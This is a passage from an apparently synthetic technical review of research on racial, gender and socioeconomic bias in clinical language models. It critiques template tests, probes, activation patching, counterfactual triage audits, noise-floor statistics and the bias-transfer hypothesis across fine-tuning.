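| Diabetes | 3,600 | 56.3% | −0.15 | +1.07* |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 256 | 51.9% | +0.04 | +0.72* |
| Painkillers | 480 | 56.9% | −0.83 | −0.18 |
| HIV | 3,600 | 64.6% | −0.19 | +1.86* |
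| Hypertension | 10,800 | 55.8% | −0.02 | +0.84* |
| Mental illness | 9,000 | 48.4% | −0.25* | +0.35* |

The number of topics with significant differences rose from two to seven. That count is a crude measure because significance depends heavily on the number of templates. SciBERT's small difference for heart disease, measured with 18,000 templates, is significant, but its much larger difference for painkillers, measured with 480, is not. The templates are also not independent observations, because the team made many of them by inserting different terms for a condition into the same sentence patterns. The more convincing result is that all eight scores moved towards men.

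Zhang and colleagues attribute this shift to the notes, in which men are the majority for most of these conditions. But the score already corrects for how often the model predicts a man. About 56% of the patients in their main group of prediction tasks were men, so if the model reflected the patients accurately, a condition with 56% men should score roughly zero. HIV should score about 0.36, but it scored 1.86. Mental illness should score about −0.3, because most of those patients were women, but it scored +0.35. The model may have exaggerated or distorted the associations in the notes. The mismatch may also come from the baseline, which uses a hidden word rather than an average disease.

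The second half of the study trained classifiers on the model's frozen vectors for 57 tasks. One was predicting death in hospital, and the rest were 28 diagnosis tasks, each run once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note. The true-positive rate differed significantly between men and women in 13 tasks, and was higher for men in eight of those. It differed significantly between English speakers and others in seven tasks, and was higher for the others in most of those. For Hispanic patients, it was significantly lower than for at least one other group in seven tasks and never significantly higher.

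Running 57 tests at the 95% level would produce about three false positives on average, even if no gap existed. The racial comparisons would raise that number, because the team compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most. Many of the gaps by ethnicity and insurance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. But every classifier used the same checkpoint, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to separate the sources of bias.

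They also tried to remove gender from the model during continued pretraining. A second network was trained to predict the patient's gender from BERT's vectors, while BERT was trained to make those predictions fail. The number of tasks with a significant gap in the true-positive rate fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a gap in the true-negative rate stayed at 20. The second network did fail during training, but a new classifier could still recover gender from the finished model's vectors. The team doubted that complete removal would be desirable, since it would push predictors towards demographic parity even where disease rates differ.

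### Filling in the diagnosis

A test can also run in the other direction, with the group stated and the disease hidden. In *Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models*, Kim, Kim and Johnson (2023) gave models sentences such as "A woman is diagnosed with ___" and measured how much the lists of predicted diagnoses overlapped across groups, with 1 meaning identical lists.

The lists of diagnoses for men and women overlapped by 0.86 to 0.91 in three biomedical models and by 0.71 in the original BERT. For race and age, the biomedical models' lists overlapped less than BERT's (about 0.68 against 0.79 for race). Training on medical text seems to have reduced one bias and increased two others, but the measure is coarse because it ignores how probable each diagnosis was. In some respects, the choice of model also mattered more than the patient's group. BioBERT's top diagnosis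 was malaria for every group except men, probably because it was trained on research papers rather than on any hospital's cases.

Kim and colleagues then tested for a bias known among doctors, who estimate a lower chance of coronary artery disease in women than in men with the same presentation. Two measures gave opposite results. The first, the probability of male and female words in sentences about the disease, favoured women. The second, the probability of the rest of the sentence given the group word, favoured men.

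The first measure did not correct for how common each group word usually is. Its probabilities were also below one in 10,000, so the templates would fail the naturalness check described above. These problems may explain some of the conflict, but a team that had run only one of the two measures would not have noticed it.

### Did ClinicalBERT create its own bias?

In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Kehinde Soetan examined words about behaviour instead of diagnoses. Soetan inserted eight combinations of race and sex into each of 98 sentences from MIMIC-III notes, then compared ClinicalBERT's probabilities for words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed" with its probabilities for the same words when the patient was a white man. Because each comparison uses the same word in the same sentence, it needs no correction for how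 common the word is.

Soetan then compared each significant difference with word frequencies in the hospital notes about each racial group. Of the 32 differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan concludes that the model itself generates most of the bias, and that rebalancing the training data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

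The main problem with this conclusion is that ClinicalBERT was trained on other text before the hospital notes. The version that Soetan audited started from the weights of BioBERT, which is BERT with further training on biomedical papers (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019, *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*). An association that contradicts the notes could have come from those papers, or from the books and Wikipedia articles that BERT was trained on. Running the same 98 templates on BERT and BioBERT would test this, much as *Hurtful Words* compared SciBERT before and after its training on notes.

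Word frequencies are also a poor guide to what the model could have learned from the notes. The audit counted "refused" anywhere in a patient's notes, even if a relative had refused something, and took the patient's race from the hospital database, which ClinicalBERT was not trained on. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that only 4.3% of the MIMIC-III discharge summaries in their dataset mentioned race. So "refused" could be twice as frequent in Black patients' notes while rarely occurring near the word "Black".

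*Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019), a general-domain study, used a better baseline, which was how often a word occurs within a few words of a gendered word. Soetan acknowledges that the audit's frequencies do not account for context.

The frequencies also seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, as expected from a sample of about 2,100 words. The Hispanic rates fit a sample of about 2,400. If so, "agitated" occurred once in the Hispanic sample, a rate of 4.17, compared with 4.38 for white patients. The model gave the word a higher probability for Hispanic men than for white men. Under the paper's rule, this is a contradiction, but one more occurrence in the Hispanic sample would have made it an agreement.

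Even the number of findings is uncertain. The abstract and results give 32, but the methods section and detailed tables give 17. The paper reports that all 17 remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing. Because the weakest findings have p-values of 0.050, that is possible only if the correction covered no more than 17 comparisons. But there were at least 49, because seven words produced a finding and each was tested for seven groups.

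Five findings remain significant after correction for 49 comparisons. ClinicalBERT gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for Black men and Black women than for white men, and it gave "agitated" a lower probability for Black women. These findings are plausible evidence that the model carries racial associations, but they do not show where it acquired them.

### Probing

Template tests measure only the words a model produces. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a general-domain study of BERT, points out that template scores alone cannot measure how context changes the model's internal representation of gender. Researchers have to examine the model's vectors to measure that.

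A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a patient's group from a language model's internal vectors. They leave the language model unchanged and test the probe on patients who were not in the probe's training data. If the probe predicts the group better than chance, the vectors contain information about it. Even without an explicit label, a language, a country of origin or a diagnosis can be a proxy for race.

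Ahsan and Wallace probed two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using discharge summaries from Black and white patients. They ran the vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature that best predicted race responded to words such as "African-American" and to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. On its own, it separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

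### Activation patching

A probe shows that a model's internal vectors contain information, but not whether that information affects the output. Activation patching tests this. Researchers run the model on one text, such as "The patient is Male", and save its internal vector at a chosen layer and word. They then run it on a second text, replace the corresponding vector with the saved one, and let the model finish. If the output changes, the vector at that position can influence it.

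Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, patched OLMo-7B-Instruct while it wrote short descriptions of imaginary patients. Without any intervention, 98% of its patients with sarcoidosis were women, compared with about 64% in reality. To find out where the model represented gender, the team patched each layer in turn and calculated:

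rewrite score = (probability of "Male" after patching − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

If patching raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.5, because the patch has closed half the distance to certainty.

Gender was highly localised, with the strongest effect at layer 18, in the middle of the network, on the last part of the disease's name. Copying the "male" vector there had little effect at normal strength, but doubling it made every generated patient male without noticeably harming the text. A vector taken from the words "prostate cancer" also worked, and it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. The model therefore seems to use much the same representation of gender inside and outside medicine.

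OLMo made 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black and 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 38% and 21% in American data. Race was more spread out across layers than gender was, with both early and middle layers affecting it, and patching a single layer changed race less reliably than gender. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better.

The team also tested whether these representations could influence a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, removed words that revealed gender, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. The share of positive answers was 3.5 percentage points higher when they patched in "female" than when they patched in "male". It was 8.25 points higher for "Black" than for "white", although this difference varied considerably with the wording of the question. Stating the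 group in the prompt instead gave differences of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race.

The close match for gender suggests that patching imitated how the model handles an ordinary mention of a patient's gender. The race result is less reassuring because the patch had nearly twice the effect of mentioning race in words. Doubling a vector may push the model into a state that no real note would produce. A difference in predicted risk is also not necessarily an error, since women do receive more diagnoses of depression than men. Ahsan and colleagues studied only one model, which they had not fine-tuned for any of these tasks.

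### Neurons that respond to race and ethnicity

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked at individual neurons in the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the clinical part, they used MIMIC-III sentences that either stated a patient's race or implied it through a language or country. They trained a probe for each kind of cue, then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. They kept only neurons that raised the probability of words clearly related to the group.

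Direct and indirect cues led to partly different neurons. For Black patients, direct mentions led to neurons for words such as "African" and "black", while indirect cues led to neurons for words such as "Caribbean" and "Congo". For white patients, indirect cues led to neurons related to Russia, because Russian was the most common language recorded for them in these sentences. Some neurons carried harmful associations. One Qwen neuron linked to Black patients raised the probability of "racist" and "segregation", and several others were related to slavery.

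Hu and colleagues then asked the models to guess patients' race from the indirect cues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Strongly reversing the effect of the "Asian" neurons eliminated this error among the misclassified patients and made about 80% of the answers correct. The 80% is less impressive than it sounds because only three answers were available and nearly all the misclassified patients were white, so suppressing "Asian" left a choice between the right answer and one wrong one.

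The most active neurons were not the most influential. In Llama, the neurons for indirect cues to Asian identity were more active than those for direct mentions, but changing the neurons for direct mentions affected the answers more. The authors suggest that other parts of the network can compensate when one group of neurons for indirect cues is changed. They did not test whether any of these neurons affect a diagnosis or a treatment.

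### Why presence does not show use

Suppose a checkpoint represents each patient by two numbers: g, which is 1 for Black patients and 0 for white patients, and s, which measures how severe the illness is. A probe that reads g will identify race perfectly. A predictor that outputs 2s does not use race, while one that outputs 2s + 0.5g adds 0.5 to each Black patient's score. The probe gives the same result for both predictors because they use the same checkpoint.

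Real models are harder to interpret because information about race may be spread over many features that also carry clinical meaning. When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the "Black" feature, the share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller Gemma model and by 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a "white" feature had little effect. The "Black" feature can therefore influence a judgement, but none of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

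Removing race features had much less effect on realistic tasks. The researchers added "African-American" or "white" to hospital summaries and pain cases, then asked about a patient's risk of a condition or need for pain relief. The stated race shifted the models' answers significantly in all five tests. Yet deleting every race feature the researchers had identified changed the margin between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. Most of race's effect apparently didn't come through the features the search had labelled as racial. Finding no effect from a known feature is therefore not evidence that a model ignores race.

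Hu and colleagues argue that representing race is not a problem in itself, and that bias arises from how a model applies the representation to a task. Fine-tuning determines part of that application, so experiments on fine-tuned models are needed to test whether a checkpoint's high bias score predicts a disparity in the finished predictor.

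## Testing a model with paired patient cases

A paired-case test checks whether a patient's demographic or social group changes a model's clinical decision. Researchers give the model two versions of a case, with one demographic or social detail changed or added in the second, and compare the answers. Every symptom and measurement stays the same, so a difference cannot be due to one group of patients being sicker. A team can run the test on any checkpoint that can attempt the task, and again on the finished predictor.

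Emergency triage is a good example of how the scoring works. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, on which level 1 means that a patient needs life-saving treatment immediately and level 5 means that a stable patient probably needs no tests or treatment. For each pair:

shift = level with the added detail − level without it

A positive shift means the model rates the patient as less urgent (undertriage), and a negative shift means it rates the patient as more urgent (overtriage). Suppose that adding "uninsured" moves 20 of 100 patients by one level, 10 in each direction, while adding "homeless" moves 20 patients one level, all toward less urgent. The any-shift rate is 20% for both phrases, but the mean shift is 0 for "uninsured" and +0.2 for "homeless", so only adding "homeless" would make patients wait longer on average.

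### Labels, names and circumstances

The simplest way to indicate a patient's group is to state it, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman". Developers train chat models to be careful about race and sex, though, so an explicit label may produce a more guarded answer than an ordinary note would. A name is a subtler cue, but it also suggests a person's age, class and region.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared two ways of indicating a patient's race and sex. They wrote six cases of acute pain and varied the patient among men and women of four races, with white men as the reference group. One version of each case stated race and sex, and another gave only a name, with two names for each group. Four small open models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller.

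When patients were given names, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated pain slightly higher for all seven other groups than for white men. Most of this difference came from one of the two white male names. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than those for "Greg Baker", but only 0.01 points higher than those for "Todd Walsh". If Greg Baker had been the only reference, the model would have seemed to rate white men's pain lower than everyone else's. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, but it is a good reason to use several names per group.

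Dialect can also reveal a patient's background. Young and Matthews cite research outside medicine in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. They also cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to conclusions that differed in size and even direction. Much less is known about indirect cues in medicine, because nearly all the clinical audits they reviewed stated the patient's group outright.

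Social circumstances such as housing or insurance are harder to interpret because some of them carry clinical information. For example, an ambulance crew may have phoned ahead because they were worried about the patient, so a more urgent triage level could be reasonable.

An added phrase can also change more than the researchers intended. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi put openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 medical exam questions. Across six models, 20.3% of 5,400 answers changed. But their software gave the patient's age as 45 whenever a question did not open with an age, even if the patient was a newborn. Some answers may have changed because of the wrong age.

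### Choosing a label or writing an answer

Label scoring is one of two ways to get a model's answer to a paired case. Researchers record the probability that the model gives to each permitted answer, such as the five triage levels, and treat the most probable one as the model's answer. This involves no random choice of words and works even on a checkpoint that has not been trained to follow instructions. It can also reveal shifts too small to change the answer, such as a fall in the probability of level 2 from 80% to 60%.

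The alternative is to let the model write its answer, as it would for a doctor. Written answers are harder to score, but they can show biases that a triage level would not. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, a 2026 preprint, tested a system that bases its answers on medical literature. It reports consistent decisions across groups on triage, tests and treatment, but not on mental-health screening. The system recommended screening in 78% to 87% of responses about homeless patients, compared with 9% when the case gave no social details. Its written explanations also differed in structure and tone. Some extra screening may be justified because mental illness is more common among homeless people, but an audit of triage levels alone would have missed the difference in screening.

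Scoring explanations for bias usually requires a judgement about what counts as a stereotype. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used another language model for this, which produced 3,128 flags. More than 60% of those fell into a catch-all "Other" category, and no clinician checked them, so the total is hard to interpret.

### Ten models and 352 children

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* tested a base model and a fine-tuned version of it on the same cases, which makes it especially relevant to fine-tuning. The researchers selected 352 real visits to a children's emergency department with fairly complete notes. They added one of 39 phrases to each case, covering 18 characteristics such as race, language, insurance, housing, earlier visits and how crowded the department was. Any shifts in the models' answers occurred even though the prompt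 told them to judge only clinical severity and listed the characteristics to ignore.

The team fine-tuned the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a memory-saving form of LoRA on about 117,000 case descriptions, each labelled with the triage level a nurse had assigned. The any-shift rate was 16.02% for the base model and 5.27% for the fine-tuned version, the lowest of all the models.

Neither larger size nor medical training guaranteed stable answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 40.75% of cases. Google's medical model MedGemma-27B-IT did so in 41.18%, and its answers moved by an average of 0.84 levels. MedLLaMA2-7B, a much smaller medical model, gave the same answer after 89% of the demographic phrases.

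These overall rates are approximate. Averaging the paper's rates for individual phrases gives different figures, about 20% for the base Qwen model and 6% for the fine-tuned one, and the paper does not explain why. Another version of MedGemma changed its answer after about 71% of the demographic and socioeconomic phrases, yet the highest overall rate given for any model is 41.18%. Fine-tuning clearly improved the Qwen model by either calculation, but the ranking of the larger models is less certain.

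### Why a neutral comparison matters

Adding "English" as the patient's language changed the base Qwen model's answer for 19.03% of the children, even though English is the usual language in an American hospital. Adding that the patient needed an interpreter changed it for 25.85%. If the team had tested only the interpreter phrase, it might have attributed all of those changes to language. The comparison with "English" suggests that most of them could have come from adding any phrase at all. What concerns language is the difference of 6.8 points and a reversal in direction, as this table shows:

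| Added detail | Base model: less urgent | Base model: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

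The any-shift rate was almost the same for stable housing (18.75%) and unstable housing (18.18%). When the assigned urgency shifted, however, stable housing nearly always lowered it and unstable housing usually raised it, so the any-shift rate alone would have hidden almost all of the effect of housing. The base model seems to have treated comfortable circumstances as a sign of lower risk and hardship as a sign of higher risk. For race, the any-shift rates ranged from 15.6% to 21.0%, and the shifts went in both directions.

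A paired-case test needs both repeated runs and a neutral edit, because repeating an unchanged case doesn't show the effect of adding a phrase. Both Qwen2.5-7B models gave identical answers in all five runs of every unchanged case, but adding a neutral phrase changed the base model's answer for about one child in five.

Fine-tuning removed most of the language effect, but other worrying patterns remained. The model rated 5.1% of children as less urgent when a phrase placed them in a less deprived neighbourhood, compared with 1.1% for a more deprived one. Adding that the child had arrived during a night or weekend surge changed 13.35% of answers, the highest rate for any phrase. Most of those changes rated the child as less urgent, although a busy department does not make a child less ill.

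### Checking that the model still responds to illness

The fine-tuned model nearly always rated a child as more urgent when the team added a seizure or severe pain to the case. This test is a positive control, because the rating should change. The base Qwen model raised the urgency in 85.8% of cases for a seizure and 63.9% for severe pain. Fine-tuning thus made the model more sensitive to illness as well as less sensitive to social details.

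The paper reports positive controls only for these two models, so MedLLaMA2's steady output could mean that it was insensitive to social details in particular or to nearly everything in the cases.

The team repeated the audit on 245 practice cases in the style of the official triage handbook. The fine-tuned model kept its answer for about 96% of demographic and socioeconomic phrases, compared with 84% to 87% for the base model. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the model may already have seen the test cases in its fine-tuning data, which also included 245 handbook-style cases.

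The choice of cases also affects the results. GPT-OSS-120B kept its answer after 74% of demographic phrases on the handbook cases but only 47% on the hospital cases.

### What a stable answer can miss

A fine-tuned model can have a low any-shift rate and still have learned biases from the nurses' labels. Suppose nurses wrote "vague historian" more often about families who spoke little English, and also gave their children less urgent levels. The model could learn to link that phrase with low urgency. Comparing a note with and without "needs an interpreter" would not reveal this, because "vague historian" would appear in both versions or in neither.

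The format of the test could also make the fine-tuned model look less biased than it is. The phrases appeared in a separate block headed "Additional Patient Context". If the training cases had no such block, the model may have learned to give little weight to anything after the main description. Social details within the description might then have a larger effect. The researchers acknowledge that real notes express such details more subtly than their phrases did.

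A checkpoint audited before it can do the task may answer almost at random. MedGemma-4B-PT, the only MedGemma model in the audit without instruction tuning, gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.72% of cases. Any two runs agreed on 27.57% of cases and differed by an average of 1.52 levels. Random choices would agree on 20% of cases and differ by an average of 1.6 levels, so the model did little better than guessing. The team excluded it from the bias analysis.

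The answers varied a lot even though the team had turned off random sampling, and the paper does not explain why. Label scoring would probably have made the answers more repeatable, but repeatable guesses are still weak evidence of how the model would handle patient cases after fine-tuning. The template tests and probes used on models such as BERT may be more informative for a raw checkpoint.

### Measuring the noise floor

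Most chat models choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely word. At higher temperatures, a model can give different answers to the same case.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's decisions change when the same case is run again. The team built FairMedAgent, a test in which a model handles a patient through triage, ordering tests, reassessment, prescribing and documentation, so an early change can affect later decisions. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything, then compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions.

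Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its decision in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt did not define when such caution was appropriate, which may account for part of the higher rate. Across six models, the average noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor developer explained the order. An earlier test with only four cases gave 13.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that a few cases are not enough for a reliable estimate.

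One might expect a biased model to change its answer much more often when the patient's group changes than when nothing does. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this can fail. Let p be the probability that the model answers "yes" to a case. Two independent runs disagree if one gives "yes" and the other "no", so:

noise floor = 2p(1 − p)

If the probability is p₀ for one version of the case and p₁ for the other, then:

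expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p₁ − p₀)²

A flip rate at or below the noise floor is not evidence that a model is fair. Suppose a model would send a patient to intensive care 50% of the time if the case says "white" and 60% of the time if it says "Black". The noise floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%. The squared difference between the two probabilities adds 1 percentage point, so the expected flip rate is 50%. This equals the noise floor for the white version, even though the bias is 10 percentage points. With probabilities of 80% and 90%, the expected flip rate would be 26%, below the 32% noise floor for the white version.

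Counting the flips in each direction solves much of this problem. Suppose the white version leads to intensive care 50% of the time and the Black version 60%. In 1,000 independent cases, we would expect about 300 in which only the Black version led to intensive care and 200 in which only the white version did. Without bias, the 500 flips would split about evenly, and each count would rarely differ from 250 by more than about 22. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, uses this imbalance. It needs only one run per version, but it can miss biases that run in opposite directions in different cases and cancel out.

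The noise floor also has to match the comparison. Young and Matthews used the same random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, for both versions of a case. One of their models, Ministral 3 14B, changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.1% of repeated runs with different seeds. Changing the patient's stated race or sex while keeping the seed changed only 7.6% of decisions. These rates are not comparable, because only the repeated runs used different seeds. When the two versions of a case also had different seeds, the rate was 18.8%, close to the noise floor.

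Lowering the temperature can make a model's answers more consistent across runs. At temperature 0, Bellibatlu and colleagues found no disagreement between runs in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, and 89% less in the fourth. But the answers of a model they reached through an online service still differed in 2.3% of comparisons, probably because the service groups requests in ways that slightly alter the calculations. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the noise in Claude Haiku 4.5's answers. Voting makes sense in an audit only if the hospital will also use it, because otherwise the audit tests a different system from the one used in patient care.

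### Why audits disagree about direction

The largest of these audits, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), found many differences between groups. Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 31 versions with a social or demographic label and one without. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports a total of more than 1.7 million answers.

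The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ labels led to mental-health referrals six to seven times as often (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*). The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as high-income. Whether a group seemed favoured therefore depended on the decision. Receiving more care is not always an advantage, because a scan can find a serious illness but an unnecessary invasive procedure can cause harm.

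Omar and colleagues also ran 100 cases five times and found no significant differences between the runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that individual answers may still have been unstable, because a model could call 30 of 100 patients urgent in every run but different patients each time. That matters less for Omar and colleagues' main results, which compare overall rates between groups, because random changes tend to cancel out over 1,000 cases. A bigger concern is that comparing a labelled case with an unlabelled one also measures the effect of adding any label at all. Comparing high-income with low-income patients avoids this problem because both cases are labelled.

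In a smaller triage audit, the models seemed to favour groups that often receive worse care in reality. For *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 190 real emergency cases, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, which means it treated the women as more urgent. Lee, Shang and colleagues report that white men were the lowest priority in all seven models, but their table shows this in only three, including one tie. The bias was smaller when the models reasoned step by step. For GPT-4o mini, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men fell from 0.66 levels to 0.23.

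Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused the models to favour some minority groups. This is plausible but untested, since they did not compare the models before and after that training.

Young and Matthews found very little difference in either direction in their pain audit. After their first study, they tested 17 models in 24 configurations and added 50 cases written by a clinician. None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons across the whole study. When they corrected within each model instead, six remained significant, and in all six the models gave Black patients higher pain ratings or offered them opioids more often. The largest difference in pain rating on the clinician's cases was 0.17 points out of 10.

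The opioid results are less certain. In the six original cases, the data could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. In the clinician's cases, the researchers could rule out a gap of more than 10 points in how often patients were offered an opioid for all but nine of 238 comparisons. Some of that agreement was almost inevitable, because nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases offered an opioid to at least 95% of white men, so no other group could have been offered one much more often. Differences between models were far larger. The share of white men offered a high dose ranged from 6% to 93%, so the choice of base model matters for reasons beyond fairness.

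A case can reveal bias only if it leaves the model room for judgement. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the cases, and the four models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Those cases would have shown almost no bias, however the models judged pain.

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between clear and ambiguous cases. Ten models diagnosed anorexia in almost every clear case, whatever the patient's group. In ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino and Latina patients, compared with 25% of white patients.

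These large differences are hard to accept at face value. Across 720 answers, none of the ten models diagnosed depression in a white woman, which means they diagnosed it in about half of the white men. Such a sharp split across models from five developers would be surprising if the clinical text was identical for both sexes. McCalla and colleagues say it was, but an independent check of the cases would be worthwhile.

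The age of the models may also explain some of the disagreement. Young and Matthews note that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain differently by race and sex, whereas most later studies of direct pain assessment found no such difference. They suspect that instruction tuning removed the most obvious bias, at least in short tasks with clear labels. Models may still respond to social circumstances. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit that judged decisions against patients' later outcomes. Mentioning homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

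## Whether bias in a checkpoint survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model, so a biased checkpoint may not produce a biased predictor. In the strong version of the hypothesis that bias transfers, the checkpoint mostly determines the disparity in the finished predictor. In the weak version, the checkpoint contributes to the disparity, but the task data may matter more.

Suppose a team fine-tunes checkpoints A and B separately on records from two hospitals. The gap between men and women is 10 points for A and 9 for B with the first hospital's records, and 4 points for A and 3 for B with the second's. Switching checkpoints changes the gap by 1 point, while switching records changes it by 6, so in this example the weak version is true and the strong version is false.

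Even if the strong version is true, a checkpoint audit is useful only if its scores indicate which checkpoint will produce the larger gap, and a checkpoint can affect a predictor in ways the scores don't measure. Researchers have tested these claims mainly outside medicine, on tasks such as sorting biographies and recognising faces.

### Biographies and Wikipedia comments

The bias transfer hypothesis takes its name from a test by Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. (Their introduction uses "weaker" for the version this report calls strong.) They fine-tuned RoBERTa, which predicts hidden words as BERT does. It has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards but close to NYUTron's size.

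Their first task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using a dataset of more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. The dataset left out pronouns, but gender proxies such as "mother" remained. For each occupation, the team divided the true-positive rate for biographies that originally used "she" by the rate for those that used "he". They measured intrinsic bias with the log-probability bias score, using templates such as "she is a surgeon".

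The second task was to decide whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages was toxic. The team compared the false-positive rate for comments containing each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", with the overall rate. (The paper's formula describes missed toxic comments, but its text and charts refer to false positives throughout.) To measure intrinsic bias, they had RoBERTa complete sentences about people from each group and used another model to rate how negative the completions were.

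Steed and colleagues then altered the checkpoint before fine-tuning it, either by adding random noise to its word vectors or by replacing every weight with a random one, which erased the pretraining. For the biographies, they also applied SentDebias, a method that estimates which directions in the vectors carry a bias and subtracts them. Under the strong hypothesis, each change should have greatly altered the disparities after fine-tuning.

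| Task | Accuracy with pretraining | Accuracy with random weights | Correlation between the two sets of disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 86.3% | 80.4% | 0.93 |
| Wikipedia comments | 94.3% | 67.4% | 0.64 |

Debiasing hardly changed the disparities for the biographies. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even when the team applied SentDebias at 50 times its normal strength, the disparities correlated at 0.96 with those of the unaltered model.

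The results for the comments were less clear. Adding noise or removing pretraining slightly reduced the median disparity, but the largest disparities, such as the one for "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew.

These correlations show whether the same occupations or identity terms had the largest disparities, but they don't compare the sizes of the disparities. If pretraining doubled every disparity on the team's logarithmic scale, the correlation would still be 1. The paper's charts show disparities of similar size for the biographies, which is strong evidence against the strong hypothesis on that task. For the comments, a correlation of 0.64 means the two sets of disparities share only about 41% of their variation (0.64 squared). The checkpoint may account for some of the rest, but so may the poor accuracy of the model with random weights.

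### What the regression can and cannot show

In the unaltered model, intrinsic bias and downstream disparity had a correlation of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. That could mean that bias transfers. It could also mean that the pretraining text and the task data reflect the same culture, since both describe nurses mostly as women. Steed and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a regression. For the biographies, it was roughly:

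log disparity = a + b₁ × intrinsic bias + b₂ × share of "she" biographies + adjustments for template and model version

When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10 percentage points higher, the true-positive ratio was about 6.5% more favourable to women. Intrinsic bias had a far smaller effect, in the opposite direction to the one transfer would predict. When the checkpoint's association between an occupation and "she" was weaker by 0.3, the ratio was 0.5% more favourable to women. In the unaltered model, the coefficient on intrinsic bias (b₁) was positive, but it turned negative when the team added the share of "she" biographies to the regression. The fine-tuning data therefore explained the apparent transfer.

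For the comments, intrinsic bias did matter. The false-positive rate was 3.7% higher for terms whose completions were one standard deviation more negative, and 6.3% higher for terms whose share of mentions in toxic comments was 10 percentage points higher. The task data had the larger effect, but the effect of intrinsic bias supports the weak hypothesis.

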